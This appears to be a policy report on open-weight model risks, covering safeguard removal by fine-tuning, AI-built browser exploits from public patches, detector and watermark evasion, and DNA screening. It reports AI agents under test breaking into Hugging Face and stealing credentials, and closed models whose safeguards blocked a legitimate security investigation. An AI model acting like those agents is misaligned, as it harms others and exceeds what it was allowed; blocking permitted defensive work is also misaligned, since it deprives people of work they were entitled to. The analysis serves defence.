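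Demand for sexual images was another likely reason. Between January 2023 and December 2024, the share of new images on Civitai that the site did not rate as safe for work rose from 41% to 80%. This category is mostly sexual, though it also includes revealing clothing and some violence.

Stability AI took away sexual images, artists' styles and many ordinary pictures of people at once, so nobody can say how many users it lost over each. A developer could lose fewer users by keeping a successor compatible with existing prompts and add-ons, but harmful add-ons would then work too. SDXL's popularity suggests that people will accept a more filtered model if it is clearly better.

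A successor also has to stay available. The official page for Stable Diffusion 2 later disappeared, and users in a Hugging Face forum thread, *Stable Diffusion 2.1*, looked for mirrors. One asked for a "clean, unfiltered version".

### Making a successor hard to turn back

Mostaque told critics of Stable Diffusion 2.0 that they could fine-tune sexual content back in. This requires only suitable pictures, which are easy to find. People later did this to SDXL, and by January 2025 an add-on called "Nudify XL: Better Bodies" had 363,060 downloads on Civitai.

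In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model resists tampering better if it never learns dangerous material. Safeguards added after training leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so fine-tuning can easily undo them. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons.

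Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for technical terms such as "pathogen" and accepted the documents with fewer than two, which were about 92% of the total. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. For most of the training data, the researchers used only the first stage and removed all of the remaining 8%, including many harmless documents.

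The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a biology test that did not let them compare the possible answers. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of specialist biology text for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading older safeguard but did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. This matters for a successor because honest users also fine-tune models and can remove safeguards by accident.

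The attack took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 an hour each, so computing power is a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues think the shortage of specialist data is a bigger one. The documents they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons research, came from a project that cost more than $200,000. The shortage may also explain why filtering worked better here than in Stable Diffusion, since nude pictures are much easier to collect than thousands of expert documents on dangerous viruses.

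An attacker can also get around training-data filtering by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt, because the model can use information it never learned. Circuit breaking, an older safeguard that scrambles how a model processes harmful topics, helped against this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the relevant text. Filtering out toxic language has worked less well than filtering out biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to help with biology but not to be abusive.

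These were small models tested on multiple-choice questions, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, was ineffective, and suggest that success may depend on the details of how developers do it. Filtering is also a slow response to a danger discovered after release, because the developer has to train a new model from the beginning. Stability AI could produce 2.1 in two weeks because it only adjusted 2.0.

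### Why hacking is harder than biology

A developer can leave most of virology out of a model and still have a good coding assistant, but hacking is much harder to separate from what customers want. A model needs largely the same skill to find a flaw for a programmer who wants to fix it as for an attacker who wants to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without damaging defensive skills.

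Removing every document about software flaws would probably make a model worse at writing secure code, so fewer people would switch to it. It might not make the model safe either, since general skill in programming and reasoning may be enough to work out an attack. The paste-in problem is also worse for hacking, because an attacker can often give the model the target's source code, which contains the flaw.

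A narrower change might work better. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. A successor without that training, or without collections of working exploits in its data, might be worse at attacks but almost as good at everyday programming. Z.ai could test this by training and comparing two models that differ only in that change, preferably on a small scale first.

### Promoting Western models to displace Chinese ones

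Some American campaigners and politicians, including the House chairmen who want Chinese models out of federal contracts, hope to replace Chinese open models with domestic ones. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* presents the ATOM Project, a campaign for more investment in American open models, as a response to losing ground to China. Much of this effort is about competition, but a domestic model could also improve security for a business that worries about backdoors or insecure code in a Chinese one. Such a business wants to avoid the danger, so it has good reason to accept a good replacement.

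Chinese models have nevertheless gained ground. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks downloads, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts research papers that relied on a single family of models. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Hugging Face and Alibaba, the Chinese maker of the Qwen models.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2025 (*The ATOM Report*) | 97 million | 177 million |
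| Total downloads by March 2026 (*The ATOM Report*) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of single-family papers in 2026 (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | Qwen 22.0% | Google's Gemma 1.9%, gpt-oss 0.7% |
| Downloads reported in August 2026 (Fortune) | Qwen over 3 billion in six months | Google 418 million, Meta 227 million in 2026 |

The download counts clearly use different methods, since Alibaba's figure for six months is more than twice *The ATOM Report*'s total for all Chinese models up to March. Alibaba also benefits from reporting a large number. But all three sources put Chinese models ahead in 2026. American downloads quadrupled in the year to March, so promotion may have helped, though not enough for American models to catch up.

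Individual American models can still compete. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, gpt-oss was strong at the start of 2026, while adoption of models from Z.ai and Moonshot was quite limited. Qwen accounted for most adoption of Chinese models. An American model that won over many Qwen users could therefore change the adoption totals for American and Chinese models but have almost no effect on people who use GLM-5.3 for hacking.

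If an American model became the most popular, people would probably remove its safeguards too. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that the Chinese share of new uncensored models and related files on Hugging Face rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025. The makers of these models seem to have chosen Qwen, a Chinese model family, mainly because it was widely used. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety tests, and that hundreds of abliterated versions appeared after its release.

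### When the successor is more dangerous

The main objection to substitution is that a model good enough to attract users is usually more capable than the old one, and may be more dangerous once somebody strips its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate this danger by multiplying two test results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on dangerous topics × share of harmful requests answered

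They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes before and after removing the safeguards. One of their methods was to fine-tune a model on just 51 harmful requests with helpful answers. The larger the model, the more dangerous capability this released. An invented example shows how a successor can look safer and be worse:

| Model (invented) | Accuracy | Requests answered | Dangerous capability | The same if it answers 95% |
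|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Successor | 70% | 5% | 0.04 | 0.67 |

With its safeguards intact, the successor scores less than a fifth as high as the old model, but without them it scores 40% higher. Real differences are harder to measure because a multiple-choice knowledge test is only a rough guide to what somebody could do with the model.

The image generator Flux is an example of the problem, although Black Forest Labs did not release it as a safer replacement. It made better pictures than earlier open models and was easy to customise. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, 44.3% of the Flux LoRAs they examined there imitated real people. GLM-5.3 was likewise much better at building exploits than its predecessor.

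A safer successor could draw users away without being better at everything. Many users would switch to a model that was faster, needed less memory or worked better in their language, even if it knew no more about weapons or exploits. In biology, filtering the training data could help to limit dangerous knowledge while keeping the model useful. This approach is less promising for hacking, because programming is one of the main things people want from a model, and the same skill helps with hacking.

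A developer could also offer the successor only as a closed model, which it could still filter and withdraw. A low price might attract businesses that use open models mainly to save money. It would not attract people who need to run a model privately or without a provider's filters, as Hugging Face's security team did in July 2026.

Before publishing a successor's weights, the developer should remove the safeguards from both models and compare how dangerous they are, since attackers can also remove them. If the successor is more dangerous without safeguards, its release is hard to justify as a safety measure, even if it attracts many ordinary users. The case for release is stronger if attackers can already download an equally capable model from another developer, which OpenAI found was largely true for gpt-oss in biology.

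## How can defenders fix what the model is able to attack?

Attackers who keep a private copy of GLM-5.3 will not switch to a safer model, but they still need a flaw to exploit. Defenders can download the same weights, use the model to search their own software for flaws, and repair the ones it finds before an attacker finds them. A repair works against every copy of the model, including copies nobody knows about.

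In spring 2026, Mozilla used a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser so that it could fix them. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI had found 271 of them. Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, meaning that an attacker could exploit them just by getting somebody to visit a malicious page.

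Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that making flaws easier to find favours defenders in the long run. An attacker can spend months of expert work finding a single flaw, while a defender has to find as many as possible. This gave attackers an advantage when only skilled people could find the subtlest flaws. Mozilla had seen no type of flaw that people could find but Claude Mythos Preview could not.

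Layered protections can stay effective even when attackers become much better at finding individual flaws. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes tests in which the model started as if it had already taken over the part of the browser that displays websites. It still failed to get past some of Firefox's layered protections.

### Where repairs work and where they don't

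Repair works best when one organisation controls the software and can update it everywhere. A company that runs an online service can fix its own servers without its customers having to do anything. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that companies used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. This was faster than open-source repairs, which usually depend on volunteers. Anthropic thinks the difference was largely because the companies were fixing their own code.

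Fixing software flaws works worst on old equipment, such as the NHS's MRI scanners in 2017 or devices that still run the Boa web server. Finding another flaw in such a device achieves little if nobody can install a fix. jyn gives the example of a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012 and so gains nothing from a fix to Linux.

The owners of these machines can replace them or disconnect them from the internet. They can also take precautions that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) and detailed logs.

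### The patch gap

Publishing a fix can help attackers. Firefox is open-source, so its programmers often add a fix to the public code before users receive it in an update. Anyone can then compare the old and new code to look for the flaw that was fixed. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take a lot of time and expertise.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model only information that was public when Mozilla released that version. GLM-5.3 built a webpage that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, and the visitor only had to open the page. The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October,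 for about $1,000 in computing each. It had up to 48 hours, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

The $1,000 covers only the attack. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal would not need to repeat all of that research, but would have to do some preparation and then attract victims to the page. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, though the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

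Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after Epoch had spent around $100,000. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. But Anthropic had found that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash could build a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40. Both results could be right if Anthropic set an easier task, such as attacking an older version or only one part of the browser.

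An earlier experiment with a closed model suggests why all six Firefox versions were exploited. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, or 44%. An attacker needs only one usable patch in each release. If each patch independently had a 44% chance of yielding an exploit, a release with four patches would yield at least one about 90% of the time.

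Keeping the source code secret doesn't solve the problem. In the same experiment, Claude Mythos Preview built complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, by working from the compiled programs. Epoch has not tested whether open models can do this too. For closed software, the danger lasts from the update's release until each user installs it.

Epoch's attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also used a second, undisclosed flaw to get past the browser's normal protections. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Future attackers will have to find another such flaw, which should make patch-gap attacks harder. But each fix that becomes public before it reaches users can still give them a starting point.

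### What it takes to shorten the gap

The obvious remedy is to release updates more often. A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose that fixes become public at random times, that each goes out with the next release, and that users install it immediately. If releases are *L* days apart and an attacker needs *T* days to build an exploit, then users face a working attack for an average of

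(*L* − *T*)² / 2*L* days per fix

as long as *T* is shorter than *L*. The table uses Epoch's 48-hour limit and its fastest time of 12 hours.

| Time between releases | Average exposure if the attack takes 48 hours | If it takes 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 12.1 days | 13.5 days |
| 2 weeks | 5.1 days | 6.5 days |
| 1 week | 1.8 days | 3.0 days |
| Half a week | 0.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 day | None | 0.1 days |

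Halving the time between releases cuts the exposure by more than half, because some fixes reach users before an attacker can exploit the flaws. Real exposure is longer, since fixes often wait for testing and many people delay restarting their browser.

Browser makers are already releasing updates faster. Ament and colleagues note that Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. In August, TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that Google was testing two security updates a week, after two versions of Chrome had fixed 1,072 security bugs between them. Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes* explains that the company has also started to publish a new main version every two weeks. Google keeps a slower edition for organisations that cannot manage that pace, but recommends the two-week one as more secure.

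Updating software faster leaves less time to find out whether an update breaks something. A browser maker can usually correct a bad update within days. A hospital or power company may have to test each update on its own equipment first, so it cannot simply copy the browser makers' schedule.

Developers can also keep a fix private until they are ready to release it. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and advise against patching several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. In an open-source project, keeping a fix private means fewer people can check it.

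Some maintainers of open-source projects doubt that keeping flaws secret still achieves much. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Lang (2026) argues that developers should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Someone else who asks a model a similar question will probably get a similar answer, and Lang had seen duplicate reports. This is a good argument against keeping a flaw secret for months, but a weaker one against holding back a fix for a few days. A published fix shows attackers exactly where to look, while finding the flaw unaided may require searching millions of lines of code.

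### How many flaws were found, and how many fixed?

Three AI developers have set up programmes to help defenders find flaws early. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has the largest reported total, with its first 50 or so partners, which maintain important software, finding more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about the first month. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join. Anthropic has not published a total for how many of their findings the partners have fixed, but some clearly fixed many. These include Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, a security company whose latest release at the time had more than five times the usual number of patches.

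Anthropic publishes better figures for its own, separate scan of open-source software. According to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects by 2 November and knew that the projects had patched 629 of them.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes the Patch the Planet project, in which the security company Trail of Bits checks AI findings and helps write fixes. The *Daybreak* page lists 858 issues and 143 accepted fixes, while a Trail of Bits tracker lists 2,036 potential bugs and 466 fixes. Neither page is dated, but the tracker covers more projects, so its counts may be higher simply because it is more recent.

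Z.ai has its own public ledger of findings, which had 2,436 entries on 18 August, according to noze's article *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai had published the details of 53 and was keeping the rest private. Outside groups had submitted many of the findings, including 1,364 from one company, Clouditera Security, so the total doesn't measure what GLM-5.3 can find by itself. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai also promised an "Open Source Shield" to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its models, according to Baptista and Chen.

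| Programme | Found or reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, May 2026 (high or critical severity) | More than 10,000 | No total published | – |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, May 2026 (high or critical severity) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, November 2026 (all severities) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Daybreak's open-source work, OpenAI's figures | 858 | 143 | 17% |
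| Daybreak's open-source work, Trail of Bits' figures | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Z.ai's ledger, August 2026 | 2,436 | No total given | – |

These shares are only a rough guide to how well projects can fix bugs, because some reports are recent, some are wrong, and some describe real bugs that the maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Anthropic may also miss unannounced fixes. Trail of Bits' share would rise from 23% to 33% if it included the 213 bugs with a fix that the project has not yet accepted. OpenAI's programme may do better partly because it offers maintainers a finished fix with the report, though its list also includes many bugs that only make one network-analysis tool stop working.

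Even so, repair is falling behind discovery. In May, Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most projects were still within the usual 90-day deadline. Between 22 May and 2 November, its models produced about 91 candidates a day, and it reported about 21 findings a day. Somebody has to check the candidates, although many will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

This checking used to waste even more effort. The noze article cites an earlier CyberGym search in which AI agents produced 759 crashes but only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities. When outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models, they confirmed 94% as real. Maintainers therefore get fewer false reports but have more real flaws to repair. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, wrote in the same email thread as Lang that "our processes are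 bursting at the seams". Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* criticises the programme because almost none of the findings had been patched and Anthropic asked the public to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has partly answered the second criticism by including a digital fingerprint of each finding's details in its ledger, so outsiders can check that the details have not been changed when Anthropic publishes them. But outsiders can't use the fingerprints to judge findings that are still secret.

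Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that some projects appear to have released a fix before Anthropic reported the flaw. In at least one case, another company had found the same flaw first. This overlap suggests that defensive scanning is more valuable, because defenders are repairing flaws that attackers would otherwise find. It also means that a flaw waiting to be reported or fixed is unlikely to stay secret.

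Repairing a small share of a program's flaws may protect people less than it appears to. Suppose a program has 25 exploitable flaws and an attacker's search has a 5% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 72% chance of finding at least one. Repairing three of the flaws (12%) lowers that chance only to 68%, while repairing 20 lowers it to 23%. The developer can protect people more with the same effort by first repairing the flaws that are easiest to find. Running the attackers' own model is a good way to identify them.

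OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) states that "discovery alone does not protect users." The most useful figure would be the share of vulnerable machines running the repaired version, but none of the three programmes' public totals includes it. Anthropic, for example, counts a flaw as patched once the project has released a fix, whether or not people have installed it.

### Is the head start long enough?

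These programmes apply a more general argument by Bernardi and colleagues (2024) and Toner (2025) that if a dangerous capability will eventually spread, society should use the delay to adapt. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

Other measurements are fairly close to AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months for GLM-5.3, and The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. For Claude Mythos Preview, the delay was about 20 weeks.

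The software industry's normal disclosure procedures can use up nearly all of the 143 days between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits up to 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. A defender who found a flaw on the first day and got a patch just before the 90-day deadline would have kept the details private for about 134 days. That schedule made sense when few attackers could find the flaw themselves.

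Mozilla repaired hundreds of flaws and sent the fixes to its users within 20 weeks. The open-source projects as a group needed longer, and a hospital that replaces its scanners about every ten years would need much longer. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had at most 12 weeks, and most small organisations were never in the programme. OpenAI has offered $1 billion worth of subsidised access to Daybreak over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. This could help more organisations, but small ones will still need people to install the fixes.

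Defenders also face a new deadline with each more capable closed model. If maintainers are still working through one model's findings when the next arrives, the backlog grows. Mozilla's optimism depends on developers removing flaws faster than they write new ones. That is plausible for a well-funded browser, but much less so for a volunteer project or a device whose maker has gone out of business.

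The case for using the delay is still strong, because the most widely used programs account for a large share of what attackers can reach. Four to seven months gives the makers of those programs time to repair a lot, but it doesn't justify expecting the rest of society to be ready when the weights come out.

### When the defender needs the open model

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole several credentials and reached some internal datasets. The agents turned out to be models OpenAI was testing, CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports. They left a record of more than 17,000 events, too many for staff to read quickly.

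Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the closed models the team tried first were no help because the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days.

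The attackers in this case used closed models, so withdrawing GLM-5.2 beforehand would not have stopped them, but it might have slowed the investigation. This is only one case, however. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has argued that systems able to stop one such attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

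Closed-model companies can solve part of the problem by checking who their customers are. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, and OpenAI offers verified defenders more permissive tools. But a team has to be approved before an emergency, and would still have to send sensitive data to another company.

How much removing a model hurts defenders also depends on which open models remain. GLM-5.2 was much worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits, but it was good enough to analyse the attack. If a hub removed GLM-5.3 and kept GLM-5.2, investigators would still have a model that has worked in a real emergency. Defenders trying to find the flaws an attacker could find with GLM-5.3 would lose more, because an older model may miss them.

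## Can defenders recognise the model's output or block the next step it needs?

Defenders can try to recognise AI output or trace it to a particular model. They can also refuse to supply something the user needs next, such as manufactured DNA. These measures leave the model itself unchanged and can be used against dangers that software patches cannot prevent, such as fake nude photographs, floods of convincing scam emails and newly designed toxins.

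### Training a detector on one model

To build a detector for an image generator, researchers collect real photographs and generated images, then train a second model to tell them apart. The detector learns to spot small traces that the generator leaves, such as faint repeating patterns. Open weights help because defenders can make as many training examples as they like without asking the developer.

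A detector works best on the generator it was trained on, because other generators leave different traces. Resizing or compressing an image can blur the traces, and fine-tuning the generator can change them.

In *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), researchers produced such changes on purpose. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, whose images the detectors could already recognise, to make realistic pictures that were hard to detect. This took one round of training on 20,000 prompts, using a LoRA. They then retrained the detectors on the new pictures. An attacker with the weights and a copy of the detector could do the same fine-tuning. Defenders can make that harder by keeping the detector private, but then outsiders cannot check how often it is wrong.

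Detectors therefore need regular updates. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) proposes a detector designed to be updated. The detector is built from a general image model, with only a small part adjusted so as to preserve what the model has already learned about images in general. But someone still has to find the new derivatives and collect sample images from them.

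Recognising a model's output is most useful where the output itself does the harm, as with fake images and scam messages. A company under attack gains little from learning that GLM-5.3 wrote an exploit, because it has to stop the exploit either way.

### Watermarks when the user holds the weights

A text watermark makes a model slightly prefer certain tokens, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the pattern in a long enough passage. Developers of closed models can add the watermark in the software that picks each token. Anyone running an open model can use different software, so its developer has to build the preference into the weights.

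*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested five watermarks of this type in a small Llama 2 model. The researchers made changes to the model that users commonly make, then looked for the watermark in 200-token passages. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) ran similar tests on a newer method. The table shows how often each detector found the watermark.

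| Change to the model or its text | Five watermarks, 2025 (5% false alarms) | OpenStamp, 2026 (1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–99% | 99.8–100% |
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits each | 77–100% | 100% |
| Merging equally with the unwatermarked original | 15–93% | – |
| Fine-tuning all the weights on general web text | 10–29% | – |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | – | 100% on news text, 70% on answers to instructions |
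| Having another model rewrite the text | – | 79–91% |

Compression does little damage to watermarks, although Casper and colleagues list it among the changes that can make them undetectable. Fine-tuning does much more damage. A detector that guessed at random would score 5% in the first column of results, so one that scores 10% is close to useless. OpenStamp also weakened when its developers fine-tuned the model on web text using a LoRA, though it held up better than the three older methods they compared it with.

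Merging, which combines the weights of several models, may be a smaller problem than the table suggests. Most people merge derivatives of the same model, all of which would carry that model's watermark. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that survived every realistic merge tested.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found that a watermark fades fastest in text on the subject used for fine-tuning. After a model was fine-tuned on mathematics, its watermark was much weaker in mathematical text than in general text. A criminal who fine-tuned a model on hacking material might therefore remove the watermark from attack code while leaving it detectable in news articles. Code is also harder to watermark in the first place, because a working program leaves the model less choice of tokens than an essay does.

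OpenStamp changes the model's last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The developer publishes the changed layer and keeps the original private. To check a passage, the detector compares how likely each version of the model was to write it:

score = average over all tokens of log(*p*<sub>published</sub> / *p*<sub>private</sub>)

Small preferences compound, so if the published model was typically 5% more likely to choose each token, it was about 17,000 times as likely to write a 200-token passage. An attacker could try to erase the watermark by resetting the last layer and retraining it. When Bakshi and colleagues tried this with 800 million tokens of text, the model still wrote far worse than before.

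But nobody can add this watermark to GLM-5.3 now, because the method requires the original weights to be secret. If Z.ai had used it before release, investigators would have needed Z.ai's help to check a text. The result would also be weak evidence in court. Ordinary text from different sources gets different scores, so no single false-alarm rate applies to all of it.

A criminal can also choose a model without a watermark. De Gregorio suggests placing watermarking duties on applications instead of models. This could work for a hosting provider, whose customers cannot change the software that picks the tokens, but it would not affect private copies.

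### What a false alarm costs

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if few of the texts it checks come from the dangerous model. If *p* is the share of texts from the model, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a platform checks a million messages a day, of which 1,000 come from the model:

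| Detector (invented platform) | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with 0.1% false alarms | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| Catches 99%, with 1% false alarms | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Catches 22%, with 5% false alarms | 220 | 49,950 | 0.4% |

The last row uses the result for two of the five older watermarks after long fine-tuning on web text. A platform could use the best of these detectors to decide which messages a person should review first. It should not use any of them alone to close accounts, since at least half of the closed accounts would belong to innocent people.

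### Tracing a derivative or an attack

Investigators who have a model's files can use its weights to look for the model it was derived from. Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Testing one pair takes little compute, but mapping all the models on a hub is not yet practical because it would take an enormous number of comparisons and new models arrive every day.

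Responding to one dangerous model is easier, because a hub only has to compare other models with that one. But among Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories, a test that wrongly flagged one unrelated model in a thousand would flag about 3,300. Deleting these automatically would destroy honest developers' work and break products built on it. The hub would need a second check, such as running each flagged model to see what it can do.

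Existing methods for tracing a derivative model's origin mostly assume that it has one parent. They work poorly on merged models, models trained on another model's output, and models whose origin the uploader has deliberately hidden. Image add-ons such as LoRAs need separate methods, and *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) is an early attempt at one.

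Tracing an attack to a particular model is harder, because investigators usually have only a scam email or a piece of malware, not the weights that produced it. They would have to recognise the model from its behaviour. A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, which identifies it even when it runs behind somebody else's service. But investigators must be able to query the running model, and an attacker with a private copy won't let them. Seized computers or a hosting provider's records would usually be better evidence.

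If investigators blamed the wrong model for an attack, a government might restrict that model while the attackers kept using the one that had helped them.

Developers don't seem to be preparing for this work. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of 16 popular open models or model families, including Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and found no mention of provenance methods, though some developers may use them without saying so.

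### How DNA companies closed a gap

Biology provides the clearest example of blocking a later step. A harmful protein designed on a computer can't poison anyone until it is made, and to make it, a scientist usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist company. Many of these companies check who the customer is and use software to compare the order with known toxins and pathogens. This comparison relies on dangerous proteins resembling known ones, so AI design tools can make it less reliable by rewriting a protein into a version that resembles the original less but may still work.

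In a Microsoft Research podcast, four of the researchers involved describe how they discovered the problem. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to design thousands of variants of the poison ricin for a workshop case study, without making any of them. Two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested the designs against their screening software, which let them through. Jake Beal, whose team makes such software, told The Tech (2025) that 10,000 variants of a toxin had passed easily.

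Horvitz and Wittmann told a few trusted people about the vulnerability, including officials at the White House science office. One official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. The researchers then set up a response team modelled on those that handle software flaws. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially with partners for ten months to develop fixes.

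The team widened the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins and ten proteins from viruses. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the researchers generated about 76,000 variants. The software caught nearly all the proteins in their natural form but missed many of the variants. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann says that results varied by tool, and that in some cases the software flagged almost none of the variants most likely to work.

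Around July 2024, once the fixes were ready, the team disclosed the problem to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with more than 40 members, and told members where to get the updated software. A first public paper followed in December. The full study, *The Paraphrase Project* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The updated tools flagged about 97% of the variants.

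The journal's reviewers had asked for details that the researchers wanted to withhold. As a compromise, the non-profit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the sensitive material, and other scientists can apply to see it and check the work. The material is divided into three tiers: the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the software caught, and the computer code. Applicants give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of experts decides. Those it rejects learn why and can respond. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the system running.

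### How much protection the fix gives

Nobody knows whether the missed variants would be dangerous, because the researchers never made them. A later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that current design tools cannot easily change a protein enough to evade the updated software without stopping the protein from working.

Even DNA screening that misses 3% of dangerous variants obstructs an attacker more than the same miss rate would in hacking, where attackers can fail in private. Someone ordering DNA must submit each attempt to a company that knows their name, and a failed attempt may start an investigation. This is a good reason to restrict the record of which variants passed, since it could help an attacker avoid failed attempts.

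Screening also produces false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a widely used comparison tool, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a match with a dangerous sequence. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins, so nearly every alarm must be false. The companies can tolerate these false alarms because their staff can ask the customer what the order is for, but a platform that flags an anonymous message has no one it can trust to explain it.

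Screening DNA orders leaves gaps. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* says screening makes it less likely that people can get known pathogens' sequences from participating companies without scrutiny. Other companies may not check orders, and some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) notes that US policy has encouraged the makers of such machines to screen their buyers.

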